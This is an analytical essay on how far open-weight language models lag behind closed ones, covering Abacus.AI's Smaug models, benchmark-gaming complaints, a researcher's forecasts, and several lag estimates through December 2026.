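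Some users were unimpressed. In *Model is Overaligned, Unusable and gamed for the leaderboard*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one pointed out that the 80.48 average came from six tests and that Smaug did worse on others. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, it scored 7.75, while Miqu, another downloadable model, scored 8.4. The same user had also posted a score of 70.96 for Smaug on a test of emotional understanding, but corrected it to 79.75 after finding a technical error, which left Smaug about three points behind Miqu.

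Another user asked why Abacus.AI had published training data made from HellaSwag and ARC, two of the six leaderboard tests. An Abacus.AI employee replied that the data came from the tests' training and validation portions, and that the company had checked for leaked test questions. He said the aim was to try the new technique and improve reasoning, not conversation. The exchange doesn't show cheating, but a model trained on questions in the same style as a test's will probably do better on that test than on other work, so the leaderboard probably overstated Smaug's general ability.

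*Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that Hugging Face later rebuilt the leaderboard with more difficult tests that were harder to game, and that the order of the models changed greatly. Smaug-72B's earlier lead is therefore weak evidence that a small company had caught up with large ones, though the method behind the model has held up better than its ranking.

### The Smaug models of 2026

Abacus.AI revived the Smaug name on 10 September 2026 for three models meant to work as agents on long tasks, using software tools. It trained them on records of agents at work, some selected by people and some synthetic. The table gives each base model's score followed by Smaug's, as reported in *Introducing the Smaug Line*.

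| Model | Base model | LiveBench, overall | LiveBench, agentic coding | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaug Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.2 → 77.4 | 46.8 → 61.1 | 25.1 → 38.8 |
| Smaug Mini | Qwen3.8 27B | 75.3 → 76.9 | 61.4 → 60.8 | 37.3 → 41.8 |
| Smaug Agentic | Kimi K3 | 79.2 → 79.5 | 62.2 → 64.6 | 30.8 → 31.0 |

Smaug Flash, whose base model was weak at agentic coding, gained the most, while Kimi K3 gained almost nothing. Smaug Mini got slightly worse at agentic coding, but its score on JobBench, a test of office work, rose from 33.4 to 50.5. These results are roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning mostly fills gaps that the original developer left.

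Abacus.AI was involved in much of the measurement. It developed LiveBench, though that test uses questions with objectively correct answers and replaces them regularly. The company also took Flash's base score on AutomationBench from published figures, so some of that 13.7-point gain may come from differences in how the two parties ran the test. The problem is clearer for Smaug Agentic on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Abacus.AI's main table lists 86.5 for Smaug and 88.3 for K3, but the two models used different agent software. *Smaug Agentic 2.8T* reports in a note that Smaug scored only 76.4 with the software Moonshot had used.

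The most useful change may be in cost. Kimi K3 occasionally reasons at great length before answering. On a set of scientific programming problems, the longest 1% of its reasoning ran to at least 96,000 characters. Smaug Agentic cut that figure to about 60,000, while typical answers hardly changed. This is a real improvement for a company that pays for every token, though a modest one compared with training K3. Few people have adopted Smaug Agentic so far, with Hugging Face showing 117 downloads in a month.

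### Price and adoption in 2026

Developers use open models heavily and pay much less for them. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). If closed models account for the rest, they cost about eight times as much per token on average.

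These figures probably overstate the case for open models. Developers who use a gateway have already decided to shop around, and the data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Price per token can also mislead. Reddy herself told White that what matters is "the cost to get a particular task done". A cheap model can lose much of its price advantage if it needs several attempts or reasons at great length.

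Even so, with an eightfold difference, open models can be quite inefficient and still cost less, which supports her claim that they make AI affordable for more people. The difference also supports Whittaker. Developers seem to use open models for much of their routine work and pay for closed ones when quality matters more, as Reddy did in early 2026 when she tried Kimi K2.5 and Qwen for a day and went back to Opus 4.5. On Vercel's gateway, the companies behind closed models still collected about 86% of the money, which they can spend on chips and data for their next models.

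## Her predictions that open models would catch up, and what happened

Reddy makes two kinds of prediction that are easy to confuse. The first is that open models will match a particular closed model, such as Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 does not improve after its release, so open developers only have to keep improving to reach it. The second is that open models will match the best closed model of the day, which is much harder because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep releasing better ones. If open models always stayed four months behind, they would keep fulfilling the first kind of prediction but never the second.

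She makes both in the GeekWire interview and the KDnuggets article, but gives a deadline only for matching Opus 4.5.

| Date and place | Her words | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, GeekWire | Within six months, probably, "open-source models matching today's Opus 4.5 performance" | About August 2026 | Open models matched it on general and agentic tests in April | Right on benchmarks |
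| Early 2026, GeekWire | "I believe this advantage is temporary" | None | The best open model was about three months behind | Not yet true |
| Early 2026, GeekWire | "The gap is closing every month" | None | The gap narrowed and widened with each release | Too strong |
| By February 2026, KDnuggets | "the trajectory is clear" | None | Open models improved quickly, and so did closed ones | Too vague to score |

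All four statements come from the same few months, and one success is little evidence of forecasting skill. The history before 2026 does show that it was usually safe to predict that open models would reach a named target.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That September, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether people would be able to download a model at least as capable before 2025, and the question resolved as yes (Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023)). Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

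A small prediction market, *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*, also resolved as yes. Llama scored 88.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The scores were not fully comparable, because Llama reasoned step by step before answering, while GPT-4 was given a few example questions. The market's creator ignored another test, HellaSwag, because its questions might have been in Llama's training data.

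In September 2024 OpenAI set a new target for open models by releasing o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that worked similarly, in January 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found R1 12.1 points behind o1 on tests typical of that period. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues still dismiss the original R1, writing that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work".

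### Scoring the Opus 4.5 forecast

Checking Reddy's forecast requires scores for Opus 4.5 and its open rivals on the same test. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table compares the ECI score of Opus 4.5 with those of models from Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Uncertainty range |
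|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 24 November 2025 | 149.89 | 147.3–157.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.62 | 143.9–153.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 | 147.6–157.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.4–159.3 |

GLM-5.1's lead over Opus 4.5 is far too small to mean anything, and even K2.6's is well within the uncertainty, so "matching" is the right word for both. Cloutier and colleagues reached a similar result on four tests of agent tasks, including software engineering and web research. On those tests, K2.6 scored 56.3 and passed Opus 4.5, which had come out 4.8 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 72.4 in June, and Kimi K3 later outscored even Claude Fable 5, a much newer Anthropic model. Reddy's prediction therefore came true about four months before her deadline.

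It is less certain that open models caught up in the reasoning and reliability she valued in Opus 4.5. In early 2026 she wrote of a "considerable gap" between Kimi K2.5 and the closed models, although K2.5 was less than two points behind Opus 4.5 on the ECI. After trying K2.5 for a day, she was "back to my old faithful". If such a small difference in scores felt considerable in use, equal scores might not have persuaded her to switch either. Cloutier and colleagues had the same experience with K3, and still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

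She had also chosen a fairly easy target. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.00 on the ECI in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 had reached 153.72 by December. Three days after Moonshot released K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.22.

### Drawing level with the best

Kimi K3 came closest to fulfilling her bolder prediction. When Moonshot unveiled it in July 2026, the testing company Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Straits Times. Artificial Analysis rated it lower, judging it comparable to the older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

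Mozilla breaks K3's results down by type of work. K3 ranked first at building websites in blind votes by developers, and was half a point behind Sol at command-line tasks. On FrontierSWE, a test of real software-engineering problems, Fable 5 scored 86.6 and K3 scored 81.2. The gap was widest in professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Most of these scores came from the models' own developers, so they probably show K3 at its best.

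On 1 September, K3 was five ECI points behind the leading closed model, compared with an average gap of eight earlier in the year. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day, according to the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of a model at Fable 5.1's level, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days later. By 3 December, Anthropic led again with Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

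An open model has led on some tests, including the SemiAnalysis set on which K3 beat Fable 5, but no open model led overall in December 2026.

### How researchers measure the lag

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, counts back from the day a developer publishes an open model's weights to the first day that a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. For K3.1 Pro, that gave a lag of 64 days on 4 November. No better open model appeared, so the lag grew by a day every day and had reached 93 days by 3 December. Raschka uses the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis keeps it on one scale over time, whereas the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index change between versions.

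Other researchers use different tests, and some measure different things.

| Source | Published | Estimated lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months | Average distance from the closed frontier |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months | Average on the ECI since January 2026 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months | Time taken to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
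| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Length of task that models can complete |
| Hugging Face | Autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months | Distance from the closed frontier |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days | Progress Index on 3 December |

Epoch AI's dated estimates come from its list *Open-weight models*, and Hugging Face's from a summary by the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

Raschka's way of counting can make an open model seem closer than it is. Suppose the best closed model scores 60, and then a new one scores 90. An open model that scores 61 four months later counts as four months behind, though it is nowhere near 90. DeepSeek R1 may be an example. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at its release, and OpenAI had released o1-preview 130 days earlier. By the SemiAnalysis count, DeepSeek took about twice as long to match o1-preview. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference.

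Cloutier and colleagues claim that, across three eras of AI, open developers have caught up twice as fast in each successive era. The drop in catch-up time from 8.5 months to 4.8 roughly fits. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and if they had measured the latest era from GPT-5.2, the time would have dropped only to 6 months. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend.

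The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. In cybersecurity, Barry puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), which gives defenders a little longer to prepare. The lag also varies by country. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December, was 175 days behind when it came out. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (2026) has only one American entry after 2024, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

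### What Mozilla's trend would imply

Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, an independent evaluator, on how long a task AI can handle. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a given model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 that is about 12 hours. For closed models the length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

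2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one should manage about seven hours.

Mozilla also estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates lasted, the ratio after *t* months would be

1.74 × 2^(t/5.5 − t/3.9)

This ratio falls to 1 after about 10.7 months, so open models would catch up with closed models around July 2027. After another 10.7 months, they would handle tasks 1.74 times as long as closed models could.

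That would vindicate Reddy, but the result depends heavily on the estimated doubling times. If the doubling time for open models were 4.5 months instead of 3.9, parity would take almost 20 months, and if it were 5.5 months, parity would never come. Estimates based on a small number of models can easily be wrong by that much. Open developers have also been copying methods that others had already found, and they may slow down as they run out of methods to copy.

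In *Prediction*, Dborin looked at the same kind of gap on Artificial Analysis's index and forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. The forecast failed, as Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on that day.

### Lambert's case for perpetual catch-up

Nathan Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and wants them to succeed. But Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that people misread their progress. Every four to six months, a new open model prompts claims that the gap with closed models has never been smaller. Meanwhile, the closed labs have found more valuable things for their models to do, and open models have to catch up again. In February 2026, around the time of Reddy's forecast, Lambert wrote that the gap was holding steady at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine months.

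Lambert says he is surprised that the gap is so small, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more money and computing power. He expected open models to stay closest in coding, where developers can train on public code and check answers automatically.

By mid-2026 he had become more pessimistic about open models. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he expected American closed labs to "clearly draw ahead", mainly because labs increasingly improve models by having them practise real work. A company whose customers use its coding agent all day can see where the agent fails and train on those cases, but the developer of a downloadable model sees much less of how people use it. He also expected Chinese labs to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and thought the effect on their models would show three to nine months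 later. It is too early to check that prediction.

His estimates have so far been too pessimistic about open models' general ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro only 64, both well short of six months. His estimates seem more accurate for cybersecurity and for American models. He has also been right that open developers would keep catching up with closed labs' models and that the labs would then surpass those models. Reddy's six-month forecast fits his account as well as her own, because a steady six-month lag would have brought an open model to Opus 4.5's level by late May 2026, before her deadline.

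### Why the measured lag may mislead

Open models catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone who can buy access to a closed model can collect its answers, so competitors can train on each closed release. Lambert thinks distillation probably explains a large part of the pattern. He also calls it "not a panacea", because developers now rely more on having models practise tasks and learn from the results. He doubts that restrictions on distillation would decide who leads.

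Because of distillation, the lag between open and closed models is a poor guide to what open developers could do alone. A lab that trains on the outputs of another lab's model can follow it closely, but copying becomes less reliable as the lab catches up. If the closed labs stopped selling access or stopped improving, nobody could use the measured lag to predict how fast open models would advance.

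Developers can also train models specifically to score well on benchmarks, as some users suspected Abacus.AI of doing with Smaug-72B. Lambert reports many such complaints about Alibaba's Qwen3.5, though he thinks technical faults in Alibaba's own service may explain some of the model's odd behaviour.

The best evidence that this matters comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are private. The private tests may simply cover harder skills, but the difference is what one would expect if open developers prepared more for public tests. Reddy's forecast may still hold despite this. In the comments on the paper, a reader suggested that DeepSeek V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, had reached Opus 4.5's level on one of the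 benchmarks after five months, and the reply was that this sounded right.

In 2024, Abacus.AI and academic researchers launched LiveBench, a benchmark meant to resist this kind of preparation. Many of its questions come from recent material such as mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. A program marks the answers, so the scores don't depend on another language model's judgment. The tasks include reasoning, coding, mathematics, language and data analysis.

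New questions prevent memorisation, but a developer can still train on the same kinds of task. LiveBench's overall score also separates models less than one might expect. In Abacus.AI's own figures, Qwen3.8 27B came within four points of the far larger Kimi K3. KDnuggets describes Reddy as running LiveBench, so she helps run a test of models that her company sells. Fixed answers limit favouritism in the marking, though the organisers still choose which tasks count. The KDnuggets article presents her role as a reason to trust her recommendations, but the preference for Opus 4.5 that it quotes came from using the models, not from a LiveBench score.

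Public comparisons also leave out closed models that a lab has finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable 5. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5's release and, on that assumption, 289 days behind the end of training. Developers of open models also need time between training and release, so the true gap is probably smaller than 289 days. Because OpenAI's delay with GPT-4 was longer than Anthropic's, Cloutier and colleagues doubt that delays explain why open developers now catch up sooner.
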